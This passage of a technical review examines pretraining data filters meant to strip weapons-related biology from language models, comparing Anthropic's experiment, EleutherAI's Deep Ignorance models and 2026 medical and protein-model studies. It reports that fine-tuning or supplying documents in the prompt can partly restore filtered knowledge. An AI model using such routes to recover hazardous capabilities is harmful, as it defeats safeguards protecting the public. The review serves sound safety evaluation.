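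Chen and colleagues also used WMDP scores to choose among the three filters, and they report their main result at a threshold selected from the resulting curves. Choosing the best of several noisy results tends to exaggerate the effect. Suppose the true reduction were 28% at each of five neighbouring thresholds, and each filtered model's accuracy had a standard error of 0.4 points. The largest of the five measured reductions would then average about 33%, the figure they report. They may not have chosen the threshold with the largest reduction, since they also considered the harm to other abilities. They could have removed this doubt by setting aside some WMDP questions until they had fixed the filter and the threshold.

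For future work, Chen and colleagues suggest replacing the classifier with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributes to a model's performance on a given test. These might find relevant documents that a classifier would miss, but they would also tie the filter even more closely to the test, so an independent set of questions would matter more.

### The 33% reduction

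At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing gives 25%, so the calculation is:

unfiltered margin = 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points

filtered margin = 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points

reduction above chance = (8.7 − 5.8) ÷ 8.7 = 33%

The filtered model's margin over random guessing was two-thirds of the unfiltered model's. By this measure, filtering reduced the model's hazardous knowledge but left most of it in place.

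Chen and colleagues give both accuracies as ±0.4 points without defining the error. It could be a standard error, a 95% confidence interval or the range of several results. Dividing one small margin by another magnifies the uncertainty. If the two errors are independent, the error in the reduction is approximately:

(5.8 ÷ 8.7) × √((0.4 ÷ 5.8)² + (0.4 ÷ 8.7)²) = 0.055, or 5.5 percentage points

What this implies depends on the meaning of ±0.4:

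| If ±0.4 is | The reduction above chance is |
|---|---|
| One standard error | 33%, with a 95% interval of about 22% to 44% |
| A 95% confidence interval | 33%, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 39% |
| The outer limit of each accuracy | Between 25% and 41% |

The reduction is clearly above zero in every row, but "about a third" is as precise as the data allow.

The stated error of ±0.4 points is also surprisingly small for a test of this length. Chen and colleagues do not say which parts of WMDP they used. An accuracy of 33.7% would have a standard error of about 1.2 points on the roughly 1,680 biology and chemistry questions, and 0.8 points on all 3,668 questions, including those on cybersecurity. A single pass would need about 14,000 questions to bring it down to 0.4. The ±0.4 may instead describe how much the score varied when the team repeated the training or the test. If so, it leaves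 out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

On 1,680 questions, a fall of 2.9 points means about 49 fewer correct answers. If the two models' errors from the choice of questions were independent, the difference in their scores would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the fall would be a little under two standard errors. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because both models answered the same questions and a question that is easy for one is usually easy for the other. The filter probably did reduce the model's knowledge, but the evidence is less decisive than ±0.4 suggests.

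Both models were also weak, scoring well below the 46% that always picking the longest answer gets on the biology part of WMDP. A model that starts only 8.7 points above chance has little hazardous knowledge to lose, so the experiment cannot show what the same filter would do to a model with far more of it. Filtering could work better at a larger scale. Rathi, who works at Anthropic, and Radford found that it did when they filtered individual tokens. But a more capable model might also infer some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary science left in the data.

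### The effect on harmless abilities

Chen and colleagues tested harmless abilities on prose, code, mathematics, all of MMLU, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. They found no significant drop on any of these at the 0.939 threshold. More aggressive filtering mainly reduced chemistry and biology abilities.

For the multiple-choice tests, they again compared margins above chance, with a score of 1 meaning no change. For prose and code they used perplexity:

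score = 2 − (filtered perplexity ÷ unfiltered perplexity)

If filtering raises perplexity by 3%, the score is 0.97. That drop is much smaller than the fall from 1 to 0.67 on WMDP, but the two scales are not comparable. A few per cent in perplexity can be a meaningful difference between language models, and developers may use a lot of extra computation to gain it.

Results in mathematics were noisier, with filtering lowering the score at some thresholds and raising it at others. Removing text about weapons is unlikely to make a model better at mathematics, so the increases give a rough idea of how much scores can move by chance. A noisy test can show "no significant drop" even when there is a real one. Chen and colleagues report scores on harmless subjects only relative to the unfiltered model, so readers cannot see how far above chance that model was. If it barely beat guessing in chemistry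 and biology, its scores in those subjects had little room to fall either.

The tests also leave out the subjects a CBRN filter is most likely to damage. MMLU covers biology and chemistry mostly at school and undergraduate level. A filter could remove most graduate-level virology without much effect on those questions, though a vaccine researcher would notice the loss. Li and colleagues would accept some of that loss for safety. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge has both good and bad uses, and call it an open question how precisely a filter can separate them. Their experiment does not measure how much legitimate expert knowledge the filtered model lost.

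### What Anthropic disclosed

The report covers far more of the ten items than OpenAI's statements about gpt-oss, but it leaves out most of the numbers that describe the data:

| Item | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | That the text was pretraining data | The corpora, their sizes and the training stages |
| Target definition | That the classifiers looked for harmful CBRN information | The constitution and the list of named entities |
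| Labels | How the team made its synthetic test documents | The number and origin of the classifier's training examples |
| Classifier | The methods, the kind of model behind each, and F1 scores | The classifiers themselves and the exact size of the small model |
| Threshold | 0.939, with curves showing the trade-off at other thresholds | How the team chose among the thresholds that caused no significant harm |
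| Discarded fraction | Nothing | The share of documents or tokens removed |
| Replacement data | Equal numbers of examples, from a larger initial pool | The subjects of the replacement text |
| Model size and training tokens | "Medium" | Both numbers |
| Evaluation | Unfiltered twins, raw WMDP accuracies and relative scores on five harmless measures | The meaning of ±0.4 and raw scores on the harmless tests |
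| Released files | None | The data, models, classifiers and code |

The most surprising omission is the fraction of the data that the filter removed. Anyone who runs a filter can count this, and Chen and colleagues had to make sure that enough examples were left to match the unfiltered dataset. The figure also affects how to interpret the 33% reduction. If the filter removed 0.1% of the corpus, the result would suggest that a small set of documents contains much of the hazardous knowledge, whereas removing 10% would suggest a crude filter that caught a lot of ordinary science. Readers can't tell which from the trade-off curves, which show the drop in test scores but not the amount of text removed.

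Another team could build something similar from the description, but it would have to write its own constitution, collect its own examples, and choose its own corpus and threshold. If its results differed, any of these choices could be the reason.

### Later statements about Claude

Chen and colleagues write that they removed harmful information from "our models' pretraining data". This could mean Claude's pretraining data, but they do not say that they trained any released model on data filtered this way. Anthropic's later publications only partly clarify this.

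Three months before the experiment appeared, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) described the protections against weapons misuse for Claude Opus 4. They include classifiers that monitor conversations, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and checks on users who want exemptions. A pretraining filter is not among them, but the public version is redacted, and a company might filter its data without relying on the filter in its safety argument.

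Anthropic used the same standard sentence about "deduplication and classification" in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and in its 2026 description of Claude Sonnet 5.5, so it added no detail there after the experiment. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which European law requires, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text. It mentions filtering and blocking to remove illegal content, but most of the text that a CBRN filter targets, such as published virology papers, is legal. Anthropic entered "Not applicable" in the form's optional box for other information about data processing.

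Anthropic's later post *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, about research with the company AE Studio, refers to the filtering experiment and calls filtering "a blunt instrument". A filtered model has one fixed set of knowledge, so a developer that wants one version for the public and another for approved virologists must train two models. The post describes an alternative called GRAM, which confines knowledge of each hazardous subject to a separate group of neurons that the developer can delete after training.

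The researchers tested GRAM at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and it matched data filtering at every size. The gap between models with and without the hazardous knowledge widened as the models grew. This supports the idea that filtering has a larger effect on larger models, although the team measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could answer questions or complete tasks. Anthropic says it has not used GRAM in any production model, but does not say whether it has filtered the training data for one.

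The clearest statement is in a February 2026 risk report, where Anthropic writes that its "deliberate removal of some training data" had somewhat hampered the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.6, a released model, and that the purpose was to reduce dangerous capabilities. The remark appears below a table of biology results, in a chapter on new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic does not say whether it used the classifier from the experiment, what or how much data it removed, or whether it did so during pretraining or later.

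Whatever data Anthropic removed, Opus 4.6 still scored 48.3% on a virology test with images, on which human experts average 22.1%. Without an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data, readers cannot tell whether the removal lowered the score by one point or twenty. The same report lists the safeguards that protect Opus 4.6 against misuse for known chemical and biological weapons. Data removal is not among those it names, although Anthropic redacted one item from the list.

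Anthropic adds that a sophisticated attacker who obtained the weights could plausibly undo the removal by fine-tuning, but it gives no measurement of how much training this would take. Chen and colleagues had not tested fine-tuning attacks, or how much knowledge a user could restore by putting documents in the prompt. They left both for future work and pointed to experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, who had tried them on models that anyone can download.

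## The EleutherAI and UK AI Security Institute experiment with released models

O'Brien and colleagues published *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025 and a revised version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They filtered biology text out of a public corpus, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest, and released them along with a matching model trained on the unfiltered corpus. Their strictest filter cut the model's above-chance accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions by 42%, and eliminated it when the model could not see the answer options. Scores on general tests barely changed. Outsiders can download the models and repeat these measurements, but they cannot see exactly which text the filter removed because the team withheld those documents.

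### The two corpora

For the main stage of pretraining, the team used DCLM, a public collection of English web pages, in a version without duplicates. It had 409,935,485 documents, or about 500 billion tokens. For annealing they added 50 billion tokens from these sources:

| Source | Contents | Tokens (billions) | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | Web pages left out of the main stage | 25.00 | 20,491,488 |
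| peS2o | Academic papers and abstracts | 11.45 | 31,128,154 |
| Flan | Tasks and questions with answers | 8.43 | 28,632,434 |
| Wikipedia | Encyclopedia articles | 3.68 | 6,171,220 |
| StackExchange | Questions and answers from specialist forums | 1.41 | 2,478,341 |
| Camel | Biology, chemistry and physics questions with answers | 0.03 | 60,000 |

These document counts add up to 88,961,637, but the published total is 89,061,637, exactly 100,000 more. The gap is far too small to affect the results. Readers can find it only because the team published the full table. OpenAI did not publish such a table for gpt-oss, and neither did Anthropic for its experiment.

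The annealing mix contains more science than a similar mix for OLMo 2, another open model. O'Brien's team wanted the unfiltered model to do well on WMDP-Bio, so that the filter would have more knowledge to remove.

Academic documents in the mix average about 370 tokens and web pages about 1,220, so many of the academic documents are probably abstracts rather than full papers. If the filter mostly removed abstracts, it removed a smaller share of tokens than of documents, but the team reports only the share of documents.

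### The blocklist

The filter starts from two sets of papers that Li and colleagues collected for WMDP from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. One set has 24,453 papers on sensitive biology, including those that the WMDP-Bio questions are based on. The other has 66,360 papers on general biology.

O'Brien and colleagues gave 15,231 of the sensitive papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and had it extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. They then used Llama again to check that each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. Finally, they removed terms that were too common in general biology by keeping only those with at least 40% of their occurrences in the sensitive papers, which left 6,178 terms.

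The filter flags any document that contains two or more terms from its list. The team published a random sample of 100 terms, and many are names of particular viruses or laboratory materials. But the sample also includes "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", a birth defect. A news article about a vaccine or the Zika epidemic could easily contain two terms like these.

The blocklist flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents (about 34.5 million) and 9.36% of the annealing documents (about 8.3 million). The team's "strong filter" removes every flagged document without further review.

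### The classifier

Other versions of the filter pass the flagged documents to a classifier, which can clear them. The team built it from ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that suits sorting text better than writing it, and fine-tuned it on 198,184 labelled documents:

| Origin | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers and other expert-sorted text | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Papers rewritten as lectures, exams or articles | 45,801 | 18,575 |
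| Web pages from DCLM, labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

The classifier's training data includes rewritten papers and web pages because real corpora contain much more than scientific papers. The web pages are especially useful because the blocklist had flagged all of them, so they are the kind of document the classifier would have to label, such as news reports that mention a virus but contain no technical information about it.

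The two-step filter may have worked here when Anthropic's did not because O'Brien's team trained their classifier partly on real pretraining documents and set a very low threshold. Chen and colleagues suspected that their own second classifier failed because real pretraining documents differed from the synthetic ones they had tested it on. With the low threshold, O'Brien's classifier cleared a document only if its score was close to zero, so it was less likely to let hazardous text back in.

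ModernBERT can read 8,192 tokens at a time, so the team split longer documents into chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. A long book therefore has many more chunks that could trigger its removal than a short article does.

### What the two thresholds did

The team trained models with the classifier's threshold at 0.0105 and at 0.5. The discarded fractions were:

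| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% (34.5 million) | 9.36% (8.3 million) |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.0105 | Not reported | 4.96% (4.4 million) |
| Blocklist, then classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% (3.9 million) | 2.02% (1.8 million) |

Each row uses the same blocklist and classifier, so comparing rows shows the effect of changing the threshold. Of the annealing documents that the blocklist flagged, 47% scored below 0.0105, 31% scored between 0.0105 and 0.5, and 22% scored above 0.5. Raising the threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5 therefore returned about 2.6 million documents to the annealing mix.

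The fraction of data discarded is a better guide to how strict the filter was than its threshold of 0.0105. The classifier's scores are not reliable probabilities, so the threshold does not mean that the filter removes anything with a 1% chance of being hazardous. A classifier like this tends to give most documents scores very close to 0 or 1, so a small change to a threshold near either end can greatly change how much text is removed.

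The table also shows that the blocklist removed nearly the same share of the web pages and the annealing mix, although the annealing mix has far more science. Web pages are longer than most documents in the annealing mix, so they have more chances to contain two listed terms. With the classifier at 0.5, the filter removed twice as large a share of the annealing mix as of the web pages, which is closer to the expected result for a filter aimed at technical biology.

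O'Brien and colleagues write that they tuned the classifier only lightly, to avoid fitting it too closely to their data, and that they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. They do not explain why they chose 0.0105 over, for example, 0.005 or 0.05.

### How many of the removed documents were hazardous

The team tested the blocklist on 30,330 labelled documents that they had kept out of the classifier's training. It caught 98% of the hazardous ones, and 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Both figures need care, because the test set looks very different from the web:

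| Test documents | Hazardous | Harmless | Share hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and rewritten papers | 9,782 | 12,884 | 43% |
| Web pages | 1,027 | 6,637 | 13% |
| Total | 10,809 | 19,521 | 36% |

More than a third of the test documents were hazardous. The share on the web is certainly much lower, so the blocklist's precision is probably lower there.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of the blocklist's precision on web pages. The team's training and test data included 74,865 web pages that the blocklist had flagged, and Llama judged 8,538 of them (11%) to be hazardous. If those pages are typical, the blocklist's precision on web pages is about 11%, not 44%, and about 30 million of the 34.5 million documents it removed from the pretraining corpus were harmless. The true precision may be even lower, because the prompt asked Llama to label borderline documents as hazardous.

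The classifier's results support the same conclusion. At a threshold of 0.5, it kept the hazardous label on 11% of the web documents that the blocklist had flagged (0.94% ÷ 8.42%). The classifier learned partly from Llama's labels, so its results don't independently confirm that conclusion, but they suggest that the labelled pages were a fair sample.

The 98% recall has a different weakness. Every web page in the test set was included because the blocklist had flagged it, so the blocklist could not miss any. On the scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, its recall was 98.02%, or about 9,588 of 9,782. Adding the 1,027 web pages gives 10,615 of 10,809, the reported 98.21%. The figure therefore measures how well the blocklist catches papers and their rewritten versions, and nobody has measured how many hazardous web pages it missed.

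The team could have estimated how many hazardous pages the blocklist missed by having Llama label a random sample of the pages it let through. The labelling they did with Llama took only about 0.14% as much computation as training one model. They write that they did not measure the filters' accuracy on the actual corpora because labelling so much data is hard, and they infer from the models' low WMDP-Bio scores that recall was high enough.

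They did read some of the removed text, and printed two randomly chosen documents from each annealing source. These are documents that the classifier reviewed at the 0.0105 threshold and did not clear. They include:

- a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease
- a study of blood cells in patients with hepatitis B
- a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19
- an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that organisers cancelled because of the pandemic
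- a forum question about protecting software from copying
- a set of French translation exercises, one of which mentions drought monitoring

None of the twelve documents has an obvious use in making a weapon. The sample is small, and taking two documents from each source makes it unrepresentative, since most of the removed documents came from academic papers and web pages. But O'Brien and colleagues also conclude that their filters probably have high false-positive rates. They say the filters often flag non-technical writing about COVID-19 by mistake, and suggest that the translation exercises confused the classifier because it was trained only on English text.

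### The models and the cost of filtering

The models differ only in their training data. Each has the same design as Pythia 6.9B, an earlier EleutherAI model, and was trained on 550 billion tokens. To make up for the removed text, the team trained the filtered models on slightly more than one pass of the remaining data. When they used the classifier on the annealing mix, they also added flagged documents that the classifier had cleared.

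Training one model took about 15,600 hours on H100 chips, or five days on a cluster of 128. The computing contract for all the pretraining runs was $476,000. That is a lot for an academic group, but OpenAI used far more computing on the larger gpt-oss model, 2.1 million H100-hours.

The version of the filter that used the most compute ran the classifier on both corpora and needed 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training a model. About half of those operations went to rewriting papers for the classifier's training set, and less than a third to running the classifier. The team left out the blocklist because they considered its compute negligible.

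Filtering took a larger share of hardware time than of computation. O'Brien and colleagues report that the full filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s. That is about 2,880 chip-hours, or 18% of the time needed to train one model. Both figures can be right, because a small classifier processing short documents may leave much of a chip's capacity idle. A developer who rents chips by the hour would care more about the 18%.

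Either way, filtering should take a smaller share of compute for bigger models. The compute needed for filtering grows with the amount of text, while the compute needed for training grows with the amount of text multiplied by the size of the model. If a model ten times as large were trained on the same corpus, the same filter's share would be a tenth as large.

### The effect on biology questions

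Models can use shortcuts on the full WMDP-Bio, such as choosing the longest answer, so the team relied on two stricter tests. The first is the "robust" set of 868 questions, which excludes 405 that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. The second is a cloze test of 1,076 questions, in which the model is never shown the four options together. The team measured the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusted for length, and took the most probable answer as the model's choice.

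The paper gives the results of four combinations of filters. A fifth, with the threshold at 0.5, appears on EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the download page for the unfiltered twin. In this table, "classifier" means the blocklist followed by the classifier:

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Robust questions | Cloze questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% |
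| Classifier at 0.5 | Classifier at 0.5 | 38.02% | 29.37% |
| Classifier at 0.0105 | Classifier at 0.0105 | 35.25% | 25.74% |
| Classifier at 0.0105 | Blocklist alone | 36.75% | 25.19% |
| Blocklist alone | Classifier at 0.0105 | 33.99% | 26.77% |
| Blocklist alone | Blocklist alone | 35.37% | 24.44% |

With the blocklist alone at both stages, the reduction above chance on the robust questions is:

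(42.97 − 35.37) ÷ (42.97 − 25) = 42%

The filtered model scored slightly below the 25% expected from guessing on the cloze questions, so the reduction in above-chance accuracy is 100%, within the margin of error.

These results are statistically stronger than Anthropic's. If the errors in the two models' scores are independent, scores fell by about 3.2 standard errors on the robust questions and about 6 on the cloze questions, compared with a little under 2 for Chen and colleagues' main result. The team trained only one model for each combination, so they did not measure how much scores vary between identical training runs. But five filtered models all scored well below the unfiltered one on both tests, which would be very unlikely if filtering had no effect.

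The differences among the four stricter filters are too small to rank them. On the robust questions their scores span less than three points, and the difference between any two has a standard error of about 2.3.

The published scores also vary slightly between tables. The paper reports scores of 42.97%, 43.20% and 43.55% for the unfiltered model on the same 868 questions, a difference of up to five correct answers. The blocklist-only model's scores on the robust questions and the 405 excluded ones imply 39.3% on the whole test, but the paper reports 39.9%. Neither discrepancy changes the conclusions, and anyone can rerun the tests on the released models.

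### Why the two tests disagree

The same filter looks much more effective when the reported reduction is 100% than when it is 42%. One possible explanation for the difference is that the filtered model still has some faint knowledge, enough to pick out the right answer when the options are visible but not to produce it unaided. Another is that the robust questions still contain shortcuts that the three other models did not find.

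A failed side experiment supports the second explanation. The team trained some filtered models on biology papers that an AI model had rewritten to be false, expecting this to further reduce what the filtered models knew. Their WMDP-Bio scores often went up instead. False text should not teach a model correct facts, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the rewritten papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better. If so, part of a multiple-choice score reflects familiarity with the subject's vocabulary rather than knowledge of particular facts.

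The unfiltered model answered 73% of the 405 excluded questions correctly, and the blocklist-only model answered 49%. Filtering should have made no difference if a model could answer these questions purely by shortcuts such as length. Guessing well from the options evidently takes some knowledge of biology, so shortcuts and knowledge are not sharply distinct.

Filtering might also have lowered the scores by removing exam-style questions, leaving the model with less practice at the format. The team checked this by giving the unfiltered model and one filtered model extra training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing those that the blocklist flagged. Both models improved by about two points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed at just under ten points, so lack of practice does not explain it.

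The cloze result is the better evidence that filtering removed knowledge, but it does not show that the filtered model had none left. The unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on that test, so there was little to remove. Other open models of about the same size score considerably higher. Llama 3.1 8B scored 65% on the robust questions and 46% on the cloze questions. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full test, to save money for more filtering experiments. Even if a filter brings a weak model down to chance, it might leave a stronger model well above chance.

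The filter also had an advantage on this test because its blocklist terms and many of its classifier's examples came from the same collection of papers as the questions. Li and colleagues did not publish which paper each question came from, so the team could not easily set some papers aside and test the filter only on questions from those.

### How much text the filter had to remove

Chen and colleagues showed how WMDP scores fell as they tightened their filter, but not how much text they removed to achieve this. The *Deep Ignorance* models provide that comparison:

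| Filter at both stages | Pretraining documents removed | Reduction above chance, robust | Reduction above chance, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier at 0.5 | 0.94% | 28% | 61% |
| Blocklist alone | 8.42% | 42% | 105% |

The blocklist alone removed nine times as many web documents as the blocklist combined with the classifier, but its effect was far less than nine times as large. Most of the fall on the cloze test came from removing less than 1% of the web pages and about 2% of the annealing mix. These results fit the estimate that roughly one in nine flagged web pages was hazardous, since the classifier at 0.5 would mostly have removed those and left the harmless ones. The figure of 105% means only that the model scored just below chance.

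A developer who wants to keep the most data might prefer the classifier at 0.5, while one worried about weapons might accept losing tens of millions of harmless pages to get the remaining effect. The comparison uses only one model for each filter. The two filtered models are only about one standard error apart on the robust questions, so only the cloze test gives good evidence that the stricter filter removed more.

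EleutherAI also published scores for models that had not yet been annealed. The unfiltered one scored 36.06% on the cloze questions, almost the same as after annealing. It scored 38.25% on the robust questions, and annealing raised that by nearly five points. So nearly all the knowledge measured by the cloze test came from ordinary web pages rather than the academic papers in the annealing mix. A developer who filtered only scientific sources, assuming that most dangerous biology is in papers, would probably have missed much of it.

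### The effect on other abilities

The team measured general ability with MMLU and three tests of everyday reasoning and reading:

| Test | Unfiltered | Blocklist alone at both stages | Blocklist in pretraining, classifier at 0.0105 in annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.44% | 75.73% | 76.88% |
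| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.08% | 47.29% | 54.05% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 55.75% | 55.90% | 55.78% |
| Average | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

The filtered model in the last column has a higher average than the unfiltered model, but almost all of the difference comes from LAMBADA, on which these models' scores are unstable. The unfiltered model scored 63% on it before annealing and 47% afterwards, so a seven-point rise is weak evidence that filtering helps. Without LAMBADA, the two models have almost the same average.

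The blocklist-only model's 1.7-point drop on MMLU is more likely to be real, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions. Adding the classifier as a second step returned about 3.9 million harmless or nearly harmless documents to the annealing mix and brought the score back to within 0.1 points of the unfiltered model's. This recovery is the best evidence that the second step was worth having.

*Deep Ignorance* also reports a separate score for MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. That score excludes virology and medical genetics because they overlap with WMDP-Bio. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure biology that everyone agrees a model should keep, but it means the paper, like Anthropic's report, doesn't measure how much legitimate expert virology the model lost. The loss could be considerable, since the filtering removed roughly 30 million harmless pages, many of them about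 infectious disease.

The models were not trained to follow instructions, and EleutherAI warns that their output is often repetitive. They are suitable for multiple-choice tests but not for finding out whether a filtered assistant would be less helpful to a medical researcher or to someone planning an attack.

### Filtering compared with safeguards added later

O'Brien's team also tried circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that its internal activity becomes scrambled when a chosen subject comes up. This lowered the unfiltered model's score on the robust questions to 29.49%, below that of any model with filtering alone.

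The advantage of filtering was that its effect lasted. After further training on relevant biology papers, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one, but their scores did rise. Co-author Stephen Casper's summary in the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly available AI models performing dangerous* (2025), that such a model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", is therefore too strong. Filtering gave little protection when the relevant information was in the prompt, because the models could use it.

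### What the team released and what it withheld

O'Brien and colleagues' collection on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, contains 18 models. Six are fully trained and differ only in how their training data was filtered, including one trained on unfiltered data. Four are from before annealing, six have circuit breaking, and two were trained on false biology. The collection also includes unfiltered versions of both corpora and the two sets of biology questions. For most of the models, the team provides snapshots taken during training, with 101 from the main stage and 11 from annealing. The training code is in a separate public repository.

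Against the ten items of a full disclosure, the record looks like this:

| Item | Published | Withheld or not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Both corpora, with sizes and composition | Nothing important |
| Target definition | The WMDP papers as examples of what to remove | The written criteria in the prompts for Llama |
| Labels | The number and origin of the classifier's training examples | The sensitive WMDP papers, which require an access request |
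| Classifier | The model type, training settings, and the blocklist's precision and recall | The classifier's own precision and recall |
| Threshold | 0.0105 and 0.5 | The reason for choosing 0.0105 |
| Discarded fraction | The share of documents for most filters | The share of tokens, and the result of the 0.0105 threshold on web pages |
| Replacement data | Repeated text, and flagged documents that the classifier cleared | The amount of each |
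| Model size and training tokens | 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens | Nothing important |
| Evaluation | An unfiltered twin, raw scores and the questions | Repeated training runs |
| Released files | Models, snapshots, unfiltered corpora and code | The set of removed documents |

The team disclosed far more than OpenAI or Anthropic did. It could do so partly because the knowledge WMDP-Bio covers is only a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The omissions are mostly in the part of the procedure that determines what counts as hazardous. The team blacked out the list of hazardous topics in the prompts Llama used to check blocklist terms and label web pages. A reader can see how the filter worked, but has to infer which topics it targeted from the sample terms and the WMDP papers.

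Anyone can download the unfiltered corpora, which contain all of the removed documents among hundreds of millions of others. The team withheld the information about which documents the filter removed.

To check the strong filter, an outsider would need only the full list of 6,178 terms, because the filter is a text search that removes every document containing two of them. Running the search would show whether it removes 8.42% of the pretraining corpus, and labelling a sample of the removed documents would give the filter's precision, which the team did not measure. To check the other filters, an outsider would also need the classifier's weights and enough chips to run it.

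The Hugging Face collection contains neither the full blocklist nor the classifier, and the paper's list of released models does not mention them. The 100 printed terms are less than 2% of the blocklist. Someone with access to the WMDP papers could build a similar list with Llama, but would have to guess the blacked-out criteria. If the new list removed 7% or 10% of the corpus instead of 8.42%, the difference could come from those guesses, so it would not show that the published figure was wrong.

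## Open experiments of 2026 on less dangerous subjects

Several teams in 2026 tested pretraining filters on subjects less dangerous than weapons, such as general medicine. A list of medical topics does not help anyone build a weapon, so these researchers could publish the definitions, labelling rules and thresholds that other developers had withheld. Their filters reduced models' ability in the chosen subject far more than their other abilities, and in most experiments this effect was greater in larger models. But none of the models had more than 5 billion parameters, and medicine is easier to distinguish from the rest of the web than dangerous virology is from vaccine research.

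### The subjects and the data

In January 2026, Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the subject to filter out because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They wanted to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. They trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. They had first tried the broader FineWeb collection, but even models with 1.8 billion parameters trained on it did poorly on medical tests, so a filter would have had little medical knowledge to remove.

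Rathi and Radford published their definition of medicine. It includes symptoms and treatments, medical devices, human physiology, immunology and virology, and it excludes public health, psychiatry, pregnancy and cosmetic surgery, among other topics. Readers can see these choices and question them, whereas O'Brien and colleagues blacked out their list of hazardous topics. Rathi and Radford based the definition mostly on the topics in the medical exams they later gave the models, so their filter and tests overlap, as they did for Chen and colleagues.

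Glarou and Jaggi used the same corpus and nearly the same definition in *DETER* (November 2026). They mainly studied active suppression, in which extra training steps during pretraining make the model worse at medicine. For comparison, they trained models with filtering alone.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained without data on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics or the Lisp programming language. It is the full paper on GRAM, the method with removable groups of neurons that Anthropic described in its post about an off switch. The team trained the filtered models as the standard for GRAM to match. They needed no classifier because they collected the data for each subject separately. The virology data, for example, came from Europe PMC, a repository of biomedical papers.

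*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and several partner institutions, dealt with proteins instead of text. The team removed viral proteins from the training data of models built like ESM-2, a widely used protein language model. Such a model trains on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and learns to predict the ones hidden from it. The data came from UniRef50, a public database with about 50 million sequences in the version the team used.

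Viral proteins are only partly a stand-in for more dangerous subjects. Maiwald and colleagues note that the developers of two released biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, had already left viral data out of their training for safety, so the study tests a safeguard that developers of biological models use. Viral proteins are a more distant comparison for large language models than medicine is.

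### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of FineWeb-Edu documents contain no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. The document filter therefore discards about as much non-medical text as medical text, and still leaves medical passages in the documents it keeps.

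To filter individual tokens, they first needed examples with every token labelled. They got these from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to one recognisable subject. They used a published autoencoder with about 16,000 features, made for Google's Gemma 2 9B. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku to describe what each feature responds to, and Claude Sonnet 4 to identify which descriptions were medical. After dropping features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600 left.

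A token counts as medical if it activates at least two of these features at four or more standard deviations above their average. The label then spreads to neighbouring tokens that activate any of the 600 features, so it can cover the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not only the last word.

Running Gemma and the autoencoder over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a classifier that needs less. It combines two language models of 224 million parameters each, one reading the text forwards and the other backwards, because the words on both sides help distinguish a medical virus from a computer virus. Its F1 was 0.894 on held-out web pages, compared with 0.812 for ModernBERT-Large, the model behind O'Brien and colleagues' document classifier. These scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which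 Rathi and Radford describe as noisy, not with a doctor's judgement.

They applied the classifier in two ways. Under loss masking, training ignores the model's errors in predicting medical tokens. For example, if the classifier marks "inserted the catheter" in "The nurse inserted the catheter and went to lunch", the model isn't trained to predict those words, but they remain in the context it uses to predict "and went to lunch". Under removal, the developer also replaces the marked words with a blank marker, so the model never receives them as input. Masking keeps the sentence coherent, but the model may still learn something from the medical words. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

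Rathi and Radford do not say what share of all tokens they filtered out at their main threshold, the one that maximised F1. Glarou and Jaggi rebuilt the token classifier by much the same method, and their own F1-maximising threshold hid 9.2% of tokens, so the original figure was probably roughly that size.

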